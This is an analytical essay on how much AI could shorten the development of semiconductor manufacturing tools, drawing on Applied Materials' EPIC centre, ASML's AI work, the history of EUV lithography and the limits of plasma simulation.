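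The comparison with self-driving cars fits toolmaking fairly well. A chipmaker tries a new machine on a few wafers before it risks many, so the trials have to grow in stages. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about society's tolerance for experiments fits less well, because they have in mind drug trials and economic policy, where a failed experiment can harm people. A failed etching test ruins some wafers, and companies can run as many as they can afford. Their evidence on adoption is also a poor guide to toolmakers, whose engineers are used to complicated models. Coleman has spent more than three years putting AI to work in fabs.

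The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users will determine how quickly AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis. The argument partly applies to toolmaking, because a single willing chipmaker can give a new machine its first trials, as Intel did with High-NA, but that chipmaker still has to run wafers through the machine.

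On self-driving cars, the AI Futures Project replies that AI needs so many rounds of testing because it learns inefficiently from data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. If AI systems came to learn as efficiently as people, or more so, testing that now takes decades would take less time. The project sees no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level.

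This is a good argument that chipmaking tools could need fewer tests. An AI system that learned more from each run of a prototype could reach a working design after fewer runs. But it would not make each run shorter, and it could learn little about a fault before it occurred unless there were earlier signs of it. The teenagers in the comparison have also spent some sixteen years learning how objects move, and nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of light source.

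The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies would have to build robots or refit factories. It considers these barriers surmountable, in part because AI could provide intellectual and bureaucratic help. Bureaucratic help might speed up permits for a new fab or agreements between companies, but it would do little to shorten the wait for a prototype's new mirror.

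*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but argues that this would not make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Tool development could follow that pattern. A machine already in pilot production when capable AI arrived would gain little from it, because its design would be largely fixed and its remaining work mostly physical. A machine whose development began afterwards could benefit at every stage, but its developers might not know for ten years or more how much time they had saved.

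## What the toolmakers themselves expect

Toolmakers' expectations fall between those of Forethought and the sceptics. Applied Materials expects to cut the time from a new idea to production by as much as half, mainly by having its engineers work side by side with its customers' engineers. It also credits AI with speeding up its product development, and ASML describes using AI in development, but neither company says how much time AI saves.

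Toolmakers know their schedules firsthand, so their expectations deserve some weight. But they are also addressing investors, customers and governments, and their figures are targets.

### What EPIC is meant to change

Applied Materials wants to overlap the stages of chip research at EPIC (Equipment and Process Innovation and Commercialization), its new research building in Sunnyvale, California. The company's *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center* compares traditional chip research to a relay race. Materials research happens in one place, and machines and processes are developed in another. Pilot production happens in a third, along with integration, which means getting a new step to work with all the other steps in making a chip. Applied claims that the handoffs between these places have delayed the industry by years at a time.

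Suppose a toolmaker is developing a machine that deposits a new metal for the wiring inside chips. In the relay, researchers show that the metal conducts well, the toolmaker builds the machine, and a chipmaker installs it and tries it out. Only then might the chipmaker discover that a later heating step damages the metal film, and the toolmaker may have to redesign a chamber it thought was finished. If the chipmaker's engineers had been running their own wafers through the unfinished machine, they could have found the damage while the design was still easy to change.

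EPIC is supposed to allow this. Chipmakers get their own space inside the toolmaker's research fab, and they can use new tools there "months or even years" before they could install equivalent ones in their own facilities, according to Applied Materials (2023). Customers would begin evaluating a machine while the toolmaker was still working on the prototype. The teams aim to work three to four chip generations ahead of current production.

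The time saved would come from less waiting and from finding mistakes earlier. Individual experiments would take as long as before. But if the stages overlap and the materials researchers change the metal, the chipmaker may have to throw away its work on the old one.

Applied also says that EPIC is only for research and will not make chips for sale, according to UA.News' *Applied Materials unveils EPIC center in the US*, which summarizes a Fortune report. Faults that appear only after thousands of wafers would therefore probably still be found only in a customer's fab. But Applied expects the technology to be more mature when it leaves EPIC, so that chipmakers reach high yields sooner.

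Early access for customers is not entirely new either. Intel has had a High-NA machine since 2023, and volume production has not yet begun. EPIC goes further by bringing the chipmaker's engineers to the toolmaker, so trials can start without shipping and rebuilding a machine. Still, the High-NA case suggests that years of work can remain after a customer receives a tool.

### From 30% to as much as half

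Applied's promise has grown since it announced the centre. In its May 2023 release, the company spoke of saving "several years". Electronic Design's *Applied Materials to Build $4 Billion Lab Focused on New Process Tech* (2023) reported the goal more precisely: moving a new concept from the laboratory to commercial use in a fab takes 10 to 15 years, and Applied hoped to cut this by up to 30%. A full 30% cut would leave 7 to 10.5 years.

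By October 2026, according to UA.News, Applied was estimating that the path from concept to commercialisation could fall from the usual 10 to 12 years to six, a saving of 40 to 50%. This is hard to compare with the 2023 estimate because the starting figure also changed. At the fast end the two are similar, with ten years falling to seven in the 2023 estimate and to six in the new one. The larger change is at the slow end, where Applied once hoped to cut 15 years to 10.5 and now hopes to cut 12 to six.

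The figures also cover more than the development of a machine. The 2023 estimate was for new concepts in semiconductor technology, and the 2026 estimate is for new generations of chip architecture, meaning new ways of building transistors, memory cells and the connections between them. Both periods start with an idea in a laboratory, which can come years before any toolmaker decides to build a machine for it. A new architecture may also need several new machines and a new process. Halving the whole path would not necessarily halve the time needed to develop each machine.

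The figures also do not apply to most of the products a toolmaker launches. Applied Materials planned more than a dozen launches for 2026, including a new variant of its Sym3 etcher (*Q1 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). A variant reuses much of an earlier design, so it probably takes much less than ten years to develop, and there may be less waiting for AI to remove.

### Cost, partners and opening

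In 2023 Applied planned to invest up to $4 billion in the centre over seven years, depending on support from the US government under the CHIPS Act. The figure is now about $5 billion, which Holloway (2026), in *Applied Materials Opens EPIC Center, But $5bn Figure Is Fuzzy*, describes as the most the investment could reach, not money already spent. The 2023 plan foresaw far more company spending on research connected with the centre, over $25 billion in its first ten years.

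Samsung joined in February 2026 as the first founding member. Intel, TSMC, Micron and SK Hynix are also partners, so the group includes most of the companies that buy leading-edge machines. Micron and SK Hynix compete in memory chips, and each will have a separate testing area with its own team from Applied. Broadcom joined to work on advanced packaging, the close connection of several chips in one unit. The Japanese toolmaker Screen and universities including Stanford, Berkeley and Arizona State have also joined.

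Chipmakers are committing their own research teams to these partnerships, which is some evidence that they find the idea worthwhile. However, early access to new machines would be a good reason to join even if the development cycle hardly changed. Applied also has a commercial reason to form the partnerships. It told investors that EPIC would help it get its tools "designed-in" to new kinds of chip, which makes it harder for a customer to switch to a rival later.

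The centre opened later than planned. Applied first expected to complete it by early 2026, and in February Applied Materials (2026) still expected it to be operational that spring. On 13 August, according to Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company was about to move the first research tool into the cleanroom and expected operations to start "in the coming months". The official unveiling, covered in Oreskovic's *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future* (2026), took place on 12 October. By then the first tool had been in place for less than two months, so the cleanroom was probably still far from full.

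Almost three and a half years passed between the centre's announcement and its unveiling, and construction took about two of them. Any company that built another such centre to speed up development would face a similar wait.

It is too early for a measured result. A project that started at EPIC on the day of the unveiling and took the six years Applied hopes for would reach production in late 2032. Even then, it would be hard to know how long it would have taken under the old arrangement. Evidence on individual steps could come sooner, for example if Applied published how long it takes to get a chipmaker's test results after changing a machine.

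### What Applied claims for AI

Applied Materials expects the promised time saving at EPIC to come from people working in the same building, and almost none of it depends on AI. If up to half of the usual development time goes on handoffs and late discoveries, the physical steps cannot account for all of it, and the sceptics' argument is weaker than a list of slow experiments suggests. But the estimate comes from a company with an interest in justifying the building, and it does not separate waiting from the other work that would shrink.

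AI and co-location might save some of the same time. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to speed up coordination between teams, which is also the purpose of EPIC. Where engineers from both companies already share a cleanroom, an AI coordinator would have less waiting to remove. AI could still add to the gain by speeding up the remaining thinking. If EPIC cut a 12-year path to six years, and half of those six years were thinking that AI could do ten times faster, the path would shrink to 3.3 years. That would be more than a three-fold reduction, close to what the optimists hope for. But nobody has shown that half of the remaining time would be thinking, and the calculation relies on Applied's most optimistic figure.

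Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told investors in August 2026 that the company was using AI to "significantly speed up product development timelines", but he gave no figure and no example of a product that had arrived sooner. MarketBeat's *Applied Materials Sees No AI Spending Slowdown* reports that Dickerson said later in the year that Applied's consumption of tokens, the small units of text and other data that AI models process, had risen more than 50-fold in 2026. That figure measures how much more the company uses AI, including in operations and the supply chain, rather than how much time it saves. A fifty-fold rise is also easier from a low starting point.

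Applied gives one number for the effect of AI, but it concerns machines already in customers' fabs. By February 2026 it had connected more than 30,000 process chambers, the sealed spaces in which its machines treat wafers, to software that monitors them and uses AI to diagnose faults. It reported 30% faster response times on these machines. By August it had connected more than 37,000 chambers.

The result is encouraging because AI might also speed up fault diagnosis during development. Prototypes are harder, though, because the engineers working on them often face faults that nobody has seen before, while software that monitors tens of thousands of chambers can learn from many examples of the same fault. Response time is also only part of the time a repair takes.

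Lam Research has published a more controlled test, in which engineers and algorithms competed to find good settings for a simulated etching process, but the test did not involve designing a machine.

Applied's hiring suggests that AI has limits in physical work. The company says AI is helping it increase revenue much faster than headcount, yet in one quarter of 2026 it added more than 1,500 people in manufacturing and customer support. It was preparing to double its output by 2028, which still required people to build, install and maintain the machines.

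### ASML and Mistral

At an imec conference in Antwerp, ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, described how the company uses AI. Vels (2026), in *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*, reports four areas: design and development, manufacturing, customers' fabs, and the inspection of chips for defects. In design and development, ASML uses AI to optimise the designs of its lithography systems and to predict their performance earlier in the development cycle.

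Of these uses, earlier prediction could shorten a development cycle most directly. If ASML could calculate that a new wafer stage would vibrate too much, it would not have to build the stage to find out. The time saved depends on how often the predictions are right, and Fouquet gave figures for neither.

ASML's partnership with the French AI company Mistral is mostly about improving how its machines run. ASML wants systems that can interpret the large streams of data from its machines in real time and adjust thousands of settings as conditions change, to raise throughput and make lithography and inspection more precise. Success would give chipmakers better machines, but it would not by itself speed up development of the next one. It may help indirectly, since engineers bringing a prototype up to its specifications also have to find good values for many settings.

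In September 2026, Fouquet said that AI's effect "on society and industry" would take 10 to 15 years to unfold. The headline of TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026) applies that period to chipmaking, but Fouquet was talking about the world at large, and the article connects his remark with long-term demand for chips. The remark doesn't indicate how quickly AI will change the way ASML develops its machines.

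ASML's plans are a better guide to what it expects. TechSpot also reports that the company is aiming for 2033 for a High-NA machine that uses larger masks, with a promised 40% gain in productivity. That is seven years away, even though the machine is a new version of an existing platform. If ASML expected AI to shorten its development cycles several-fold within the next few years, it would probably have chosen an earlier date. But ASML does not control the whole schedule, because larger masks also require changes from the companies that make and handle masks. Toolmakers also have reason to set cautious dates, because chipmakers plan their fabs around them and would lose more from a late machine than they would save from an early one.

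## Where the years went in developing EUV lithography

Toolmakers do not publish how much of a development cycle they spend thinking, building or waiting. EUV lithography is the best case for estimating this, because its researchers reported their progress at conferences for more than thirty years and several people have since written its history. These accounts show what delayed the project in each period, but none gives total hours. Dividing the 22 years between the start of ASML's programme and the first product into thinking, building and waiting therefore takes some guesswork.

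### Showing that it could work, 1981 to 1997

According to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, American researchers began testing in 1981 whether mirrors could form images with extreme ultraviolet light, then called soft x-rays, for use in microscopes and telescopes. A few years later, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT considered using the light to make chips, after his group had struggled to make good masks for a rival x-ray method that used no mirrors.

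Kinoshita (2005), in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography*, recalls that the mirrors in his first set-up were so poorly aligned that every pattern came out badly distorted. His group printed a pattern of lines in 1985, but the audience did not believe him when he presented it the following year. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories also failed to convince the reviewers of a proposal they made to the US government in 1986. The reviewers replied that chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres, which is almost eight times the width of the finest lines a standard EUV machine now prints.

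This scepticism probably delayed funding by a few years, but the researchers also lacked most of the equipment they needed. Wood (2016), a physicist who worked on the Bell project, writes in the retrospective *EUV Lithography* that good reflective coatings had only just become available in 1985. Light sources were immature, and making and testing precisely curved mirrors was "an art not a science".

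The mirrors took longest. Around 1990, the best opticians could shape this kind of curved surface to within about 8 nanometres, but a lithography machine needed 0.5 nanometres or better. In 1993 Tinsley, the American company that polished Kinoshita's mirrors, delivered a pair accurate to 1.5 and 1.8 nanometres. Tinsley believed it could make any surface it could measure, so to go further it needed better measuring instruments. One new instrument used a computer-generated hologram to show how the surface differed from its ideal shape, and another used light from the tip of a glass fibre as a nearly perfect reference. By 2000, opticians had reached 0.3 nanometres.

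It is hard to say how much of that decade AI could have saved. Both inventions were ideas, and a large number of automated researchers might have had them sooner. The polishing itself required the opticians to alternate between grinding and measuring many times for each mirror.

Money also ran short when the US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the mid-1990s as part of wider budget cuts. Intel paid to keep the research teams together until 1997, when it formed the EUV LLC consortium with other chipmakers. The members committed $250 million to research at three national laboratories.

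### Building the first machines, 1997 to 2006

In 1997, when ASML started its EUV programme, an American industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to succeed deep ultraviolet light, VerWey writes, behind x-rays, electron beams and ion beams. ASML hedged by also developing an electron-beam machine, in a joint venture with Applied Materials that lasted until 2001.

EUV LLC planned to finish its work in three years but extended the programme to six (Gwyn and Wurm, *EUV LLC*, 2008). It hoped to have a machine ready for a fab in 2004. Its test machine started running early in 2001 with several temporary parts, including a weak light source, a trial set of mirrors and a mask that could not move (Tichenor, 2002). Engineers learned about the vacuum and the sensors from this incomplete machine while others were still building the final parts, which saved time without making any single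 step faster.

In Europe, ASML began basic research on light sources and optics in the mid-1990s, according to DSPE. It presented the first results of its European consortium in 2000. It began a prototype the next year, which took five years, partly because the small team had modest resources. The last steps were fairly predictable. In February 2006, according to Photonics Online (2006), ASML planned to ship the first machine in the second quarter. It shipped two in August.

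Chipmakers were also in less of a hurry than they had expected. In the 1990s the industry had forecast that it would need a new kind of lithography by 2005. Then engineers found ways to keep using deep ultraviolet light for chip generations down to 45 nanometres and beyond, though this took more steps. VerWey thinks the continued use of deep ultraviolet light reduced the urgency of EUV research from the early 2000s. The fall in chip sales after the dot-com crash of 2001 also lowered research budgets.

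Some of the nine years from 1997 to 2006 were therefore slack. ASML could probably have built its prototype earlier without AI if it had had more money and its customers had needed the machine sooner. A similar project might start today with much more money and much more urgent demand, so comparing an AI-assisted project with the historical one would exaggerate AI's contribution.

### Waiting for enough light, 2006 to 2017

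By 2005 the main worry had shifted from the optics to the light source. Kinoshita estimated that a machine would need a 115-watt source to process 100 wafers an hour, and the best sources produced about 10 watts. In 2006, ASML announced that Zeiss's optics for the prototypes had met all their key specifications. Cymer, which ASML did not yet own, was then promising to have a source fit for volume manufacturing in 2009.

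The two prototypes were specified for only four wafers an hour, according to Semiconductor Digest, but that was enough for research. ASML reported that in February 2008 the research centres published the first working devices made with full-size EUV exposures. In 2010 ASML shipped its first pre-production machine to Samsung. The machine was supposed to process 60 wafers an hour, but *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, by Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, reports that by 2011 the light sources at customers' sites still delivered no more than 10 watts. At that power a machine could process six or seven wafers an hour, an ASML manager says in Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV Remains Elusive*.

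Fomenkov and his co-authors, who worked on the source at Cymer and ASML, describe how its power rose:

- By 2013, development systems produced 50 watts.
- The sources in the next model, which started running by mid-2014, produced just over 40 watts at first and later reached 80 and then 100.
- In late 2015 or early 2016, a modified source produced 210 watts for one hour.

ASML announced a 250-watt source in 2017, according to One River's *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*. Chipmakers had long insisted on that much power because it would allow tools to process 125 wafers an hour.

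Raising EUV source power from 10 to 250 watts took about six years and two major redesigns of the laser system. Engineers tested each redesign in the laboratory on older hardware before building it into a new product. In 2011 and 2012, for example, they connected a new pulse-shaping device to the existing machine's amplifiers. The first machines designed around the new arrangement were running by mid-2014. An AI system could have helped to choose the arrangement and analyse the tests, but engineers would still have had to build two generations of hardware.

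Wolff Zatezalo (2021) reports in *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* that the light source team at one point could not get beyond 80 watts. It spent about twelve months taking new measurements to find out which features of the source worked and how to scale them up. The prototype then reached 160 watts, and a further change to the laser soon took it above 200 watts. The engineers now understood the physics and expected to reach 250 watts quickly, but getting there took six months of adjustments, which they found the most frustrating period of all.

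AI might have helped most with delays like the twelve months at 80 watts. The engineers did not know which of many coupled effects was limiting the power, and better analysis might have identified the cause after fewer measurements. AI seems less likely to have shortened the final six months, because the team already understood the problem and had to get the hardware to work as intended.

More money earlier might also have helped. *ASML redefines EUV productivity roadmap* (2011), a report on the trade site optics.org, attributes the delay to under-investment in the source. In 2012, Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, to fund EUV development at ASML in return for shares. ASML bought Cymer the following year. Even with that support, engineers needed another four years to reach 250 watts.

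### Chipmakers' preparations, 2017 to 2019

Making chips with EUV took more than a fast enough scanner. Benschop told Hofman that chipmakers took one or two generations of chips to learn to use EUV fully, because a change to the masks, the resist or the chip-design software could require changes to the others.

Much of this work overlapped with the work on the source. Fomenkov and colleagues estimate that the weak pre-production machines let chipmakers begin developing their processes five to seven years before production machines were available. In slides from 2018, ASML reported 34 EUV machines at customers' sites and more than 3.2 million wafers exposed on them since 2013, all before the first product made with EUV went on sale.

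ASML warned investors in 2015 that chipmakers were not eager to adopt EUV because it was slow, according to MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard*. By 2018, Samsung and TSMC were satisfied with its productivity, and the first phone with an EUV-made chip went on sale a year later, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power*.

The two years from 2017 to 2019 therefore understate how much time chipmakers needed. If AI had helped ASML build a 250-watt source by 2013, chipmakers would have had less time to prepare and more of their own work left to do when it was ready. Some of the years saved on the source would then have gone to masks, resist and trials. When a project runs several long tasks in parallel, shortening the longest one helps only until another becomes the longest.

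The people developing EUV repeatedly underestimated how long it would take. Benschop predicted volume production in 2006. In 2005, Kinoshita cited an industry road map that gave 2009. ASML's managers said in 2011 that customers would start using EUV in production in the first half of 2013. Kinoshita, Watanabe and Harada (2015), in *Development of element technologies for EUVL*, still expected volume production of memory chips in 2016. These forecasts were too early by at least 13, ten, six and three years respectively. An AI system planning the project in 2001 would have had the same information as the engineers. It could have used that information better, but it could not have analysed measurements nobody had yet taken.

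### Shorter cycles since 2019

Improving an EUV machine has taken less time than creating one. ASML has supplied three main versions of its standard machine since 2019. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists the NXE:3400C for the 7- and 5-nanometre generations of chips, the NXE:3600D for 5 and 3, and the NXE:3800E for 2. Throughput has risen from about 125 wafers an hour in 2018 to 220 now. Engineers designing these versions could keep the same wavelength and type of mirrors, and chipmakers already had masks and resists that worked.

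The improvements have also been smaller. The power of ASML's strongest production source has risen from 250 to 600 watts in about eight years, compared with the 25-fold rise in six years that made EUV usable. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the 600-watt source is on High-NA scanners.

The next upgrade is expected to take years even though its central physical problem has a solution. In February 2026, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, which one of its engineers said had met the same requirements as a source at a customer's site. ASML aims to sell it by 2030. An ASML spokesperson told the German technology site heise online, in *EUV Lithography*, that the scanner must also change to withstand the higher power for long periods and move the masks faster. An ASML executive told Reuters, in an article reposted by SemiWiki, that the company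 expects customers to process about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade.

ASML therefore expects to need about four years to turn a working laboratory source into a product. AI could speed up the design of the changes to the scanner. Building the new parts and running them long enough to trust them will also take some of that time, though ASML has not said how much. If the product reached customers well before 2030, that would be early evidence that upgrades can move faster than toolmakers plan.

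EUV lithography is probably close to the longest case of chipmaking tool development. An etching or deposition machine would make a useful second comparison. These machines need no new light source and no mirrors accurate to a fraction of a nanometre, so they probably take less time to develop. But toolmakers usually announce when a machine goes on sale and say little about when they started work on it, so its development time is hard to work out.

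### Dividing up the 22 years

The table below sorts the time into three kinds. The first is desk work, which includes design, calculation, analysing data and deciding what to try next. The second is physical work that more money, people or equipment could have shortened, including periods when the project was short of them. The third is waiting that nothing known at the time would have shortened, such as running a source for months to see how its parts wear or moving wafers through all the steps of a process.

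| Period | Years | Desk work | Physical work that more resources could have shortened | Unavoidable waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility research, 1997–2001 | 4 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 0 |
| First full prototypes, 2001–2006 | 5 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 0–1 |
| Trials and first pre-production machine, 2006–2010 | 4 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 0–1 |
| Raising the source power, 2010–2017 | 7 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Chipmakers' final preparations, 2017–2019 | 2 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1 |
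| Total | 22 | 4–10 | 7–16 | 2–5 |

The ranges are rough estimates based on the published histories, and someone with access to ASML's project records might divide the time quite differently. By these estimates, desk work took between 18% and 45% of the calendar time.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the light source, because its engineers alternated between thinking and testing, often within the same day. The twelve months at 80 watts could count mostly as desk work, because the team was looking for an explanation, or mostly as physical work, because it needed new measurements to find one.

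It is also hard to say how much of the waiting was unavoidable. Early in the programme, engineers wanted the most critical parts of the source to last 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years of continuous running. No project would wait that long before shipping anything, so engineers run the part for a shorter time and extrapolate. How far they can safely extrapolate depends partly on their analysis, so better analysis could replace some of the waiting.

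The second group includes the years when money or urgency was lacking, but AI might have affected them too. If design and analysis had cost much less, ASML could have done more with a small team in 2001. But lower costs would not have given chipmakers a reason to want EUV sooner while deep ultraviolet light still met their needs.

### What a partial speed-up is worth

The following formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, turns such a division into an overall speed-up:

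S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is how many times faster the whole project becomes, p is the share of the critical path that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share. The earlier calculation for a ten-year project used the same reasoning, but there s stood for the share.

If desk work makes up 40% of the critical path and AI makes it ten times faster, the overall speedup S is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56, so a ten-year project would take 6.4 years. Even if desk work took no time, S would be only 1.67. If desk work were ten times faster and the remaining 60% took half as long, S would be 1 / (0.3 + 0.04), or about 2.9, and the project would take 3.4 years.

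The same method gives a range for EUV. At the low end, the 22 years consisted of four years of desk work, five of unavoidable waiting and 13 of other physical work. Making the desk work ten times faster would have cut the total to 18.4 years. At the high end, desk work took ten of the 22 years, and the same speedup would have cut the total to 13 years. The project would have been between 1.2 and 1.7 times faster, well short of several-fold.

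Halving the physical work that more resources could have shortened makes a larger difference. The project would then have been 1.8 to 2.8 times faster, taking 11.9 years at the low end of that range, with waiting still at five years, and eight years at the high end, with waiting still at two. Most of this extra gain could have come from spending more money in the early 2000s, with or without AI.

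By the earlier calculation, thinking would have to take up five-sixths of the critical path for faster thinking alone to speed up development fourfold. Nothing in the history of EUV suggests that it took up that much.

Like that sum, the formula assumes the number of experiments stays the same, so it understates the gain if better thinking makes some of them unnecessary. It overstates the gain where long tasks run in parallel, as the work on the source and the chipmakers' preparations did.

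## How far simulation can replace prototypes

The speed-ups calculated for EUV would be larger if simulation made some of the prototypes unnecessary. How many it can replace depends on how well engineers can calculate the physics involved. They can calculate how mirrors, frames and motors will behave well enough to skip many test versions. They are much worse at calculating the plasma that makes EUV light, the plasma inside an etch chamber and the slow build-up of dirt on a mirror. AI can make all of these calculations faster, but some of them are wrong because nobody has measured their inputs.

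### Where simulation already works

Optical software predicts the image that a set of mirrors will form, including the effect of small errors in their shape. Structural software predicts how a wafer stage will bend and vibrate, and thermal software predicts how heat will spread through a machine and distort it. Control engineers can test their software on a simulated machine before the real one is built. Aircraft and car makers use the same kinds of program.

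These calculations work because the equations are well established and laboratories have measured the properties of most of the materials. The parts also change little while the machine runs, so the results usually stay valid.

Heat caused one of the problems with the EUV source. The lenses that focused the laser in ASML's 2013 development systems performed poorly at higher power, according to Fomenkov and colleagues, and the next model used mirrors. Engineers could probably have made that choice from calculations alone, since it depends on how much heat the lens absorbs and how far it distorts. But they still need some thermal measurements. For example, the heat that crosses a bolted joint in a vacuum depends on how well the two surfaces touch.

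AI systems could set up and interpret many more structural and optical calculations than engineers have time for. That would mainly save desk work, because engineers already build few prototypes just to check a frame's stiffness or the image a mirror forms.

### The light source

Only a few per cent of the laser's energy comes out of the tin plasma as light that EUV mirrors can reflect, a share called the conversion efficiency. At 5%, a source needs more than 20 kilowatts of laser power to give the scanner 200 watts, because much of the light misses the collector mirror or the gas absorbs it.

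Conversion efficiency contributed more than laser power to the early gains. In 2011, the sources at customers' sites put about 8 kilowatts of laser power onto the droplets and converted 0.8% of it. By 2013, ASML's development systems put 12 kilowatts onto the droplets and converted 2.5%, so efficiency had tripled while laser power had risen by half.

Engineers try to predict this efficiency with radiation-hydrodynamics codes. The codes divide the space around the droplet into small cells and advance in tiny time steps. At each step they calculate how much laser light each cell absorbs, how hot the tin becomes, where the hot material flows, what light it gives off and how much of that light other cells absorb on the way out. Laser fusion researchers face much the same task, and ASML worked on its simulations with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

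*Review of the 1st EUV Light Sources Code Comparison Workshop* (Sheil, Versolato and colleagues, 2022) describes a November 2020 comparison in which groups from eight institutions ran their codes on identical test problems. In one test, four codes calculated how a simplified hydrogen plasma absorbs laser light. They gave similar answers about where the laser deposited its energy, but differed by a factor of about two in part of the thin outer plasma. The organisers traced this difference to the codes' different formulas for how strongly electrons and ions collide.

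The other test concerned the light that tin gives off, and the answers varied much more. The organisers specified the density and temperature of the plasma and asked for its spectral purity, which is the share of the light between 5 and 20 nanometres that falls in the narrow band around 13.5 nanometres that EUV mirrors reflect. For one plasma, three sets of results gave purities of 30%, 45% and 60%. All three assumed equilibrium, in which collisions are so frequent that density and temperature alone determine the state of the ions. Two other sets of results, which did not assume equilibrium, never rose above 25% and 10% at any temperature in the test. For the same total radiated energy, a code that gives twice the purity also predicts twice as much useful light.

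The codes disagreed because they used different data about tin ions. The useful light comes mostly from tin atoms that have lost roughly 10 to 14 electrons. The remaining electrons have a huge number of possible arrangements, and codes that included more of them predicted more light at the wrong wavelengths. The useful band is only 0.27 nanometres wide, so a small error in the wavelength of a group of emission lines can move them into or out of it.

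The codes disagreed most under the conditions in ASML's machines. A laser can heat a plasma only up to a certain density, which is about 100 times lower for the carbon dioxide laser in an EUV source than for a solid-state laser with a wavelength of 1 micrometre. Predictions of how many electrons the hotter tin would lose spanned six charge states at the lower density, while nearly all the codes agreed at the higher density. Researchers are studying solid-state lasers for future sources, and switching to them might therefore make this part of the calculation easier.

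Versolato (2020), in *Towards solid-state-laser-driven plasma sources of EUV light*, set out the research programme of ARCNL, an Amsterdam institute that ASML supports. He listed "What emits that EUV light?" among the questions that had to be answered for predictive modelling. By then, ASML's customers had been selling chips made with EUV for about a year.

Simulations of the light source have matched experiments in several cases. *Influence of CO2-laser pulse parameters on 13.5 nm extreme ultraviolet emission features* (2021) reports a computed maximum efficiency of 4% for a carbon dioxide laser, close to earlier measurements on solid tin. Researchers using another code, *RHDLPP* (2024), reproduced the spectrum that a different group had measured at three distances from a tin target, using a 1-micrometre laser rather than a carbon dioxide laser. In both cases the measurements existed before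 the calculation, which makes the match weaker evidence than a correct forecast, because modellers can adjust a code until it fits.

Simulations can also test lasers that nobody has built into a source. *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (2022) puts the best wavelength for spherical droplets near 4 micrometres. In the simulations, this optimum came from a balance between how well the plasma absorbed the laser and how much of its own EUV light it reabsorbed. Experiments support part of this explanation. *Characterization of angularly resolved EUV emission from 2-μm-wavelength laser-driven Sn plasmas* (2021) reports efficiencies of up to 3% at 2 micrometres and lower efficiencies at 1 micrometre, where the plasma reabsorbed more of its light.

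### Where the pre-pulse came from

The pre-pulse, a weaker pulse that hits each droplet first, improved efficiency more than any other single change. A 30-micrometre droplet is much smaller than the main laser beam, so most of the beam would miss it. The pre-pulse spreads the tin into a wider, thinner target that absorbs the main pulse more evenly. ASML's development systems converted about 1% of the laser energy to EUV light without a pre-pulse and about 2.5% with one.

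*Optimum Pre-pulsing and Target Geometry of LPP* (Sizyuk and Hassanein, 2015) reports that pre-pulsing was first applied to EUV sources that used water droplets, in work published in 2003. Experiments and modelling on tin followed. The handbook entry *EUV Sources* dates the first use of a 1-micrometre pre-pulse at Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of light sources, to 2007. The technique therefore probably began in the laboratory, and calculation helped to explain and tune it.

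Calculations by Sizyuk and Hassanein, of Purdue University, show how that tuning works. In their model, a small pulse of ultraviolet light could evaporate about 80% of a 30-micrometre droplet. The vapour then took 400 to 500 nanoseconds to thin out to roughly 10¹⁷ particles per cubic centimetre, the density at which a carbon dioxide laser could heat it efficiently. With the right timing and beam width for the main pulse, the computed efficiency was six times that of the same laser without a pre-pulse. ASML's first gain was about 2.5-fold, but its lasers and targets were different, so the gap does not measure the code's error.

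They also found that vapour left over from earlier droplets could double the efficiency of a source with a carbon dioxide laser but made a source with a 1-micrometre laser less efficient. A running source fires every 20 microseconds, so a simulation of one droplet in a perfect vacuum would miss this effect.

Gigaphoton measured an efficiency above 4.7% in 2012 (Mizoguchi et al., 2015, *Performance of 100-W HVM LPP-EUV source*), but its device fired twice a second, and a production source fires 50,000 times a second. ASML's research machines passed 5% in 2015, after engineers combined a more powerful laser with better control of its pulses. A perfect simulation code in 2007 might have found the best pre-pulse sooner, but ASML would still have needed a laser that could deliver it 50,000 times a second.

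### Plasma in etch and deposition chambers

In a common type of etcher, a rapidly alternating voltage between two metal plates turns a thin gas into plasma. Near each plate, in a layer called the sheath, a strong electric field accelerates ions towards the surface. The etch rate and the shape of the etched hole depend on how many ions arrive, how fast they are moving, and which reactive gas fragments arrive with them.

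Plasma reactor models calculate the electric field, the densities of electrons and ions, and the electron temperature throughout the chamber. More complete versions, called hybrid models, link separate calculations for electrons, heavier particles, electromagnetic fields and surface reactions. Engineers mainly measure etch rate, film thickness and evenness on wafers, and they can also measure some properties of the plasma.

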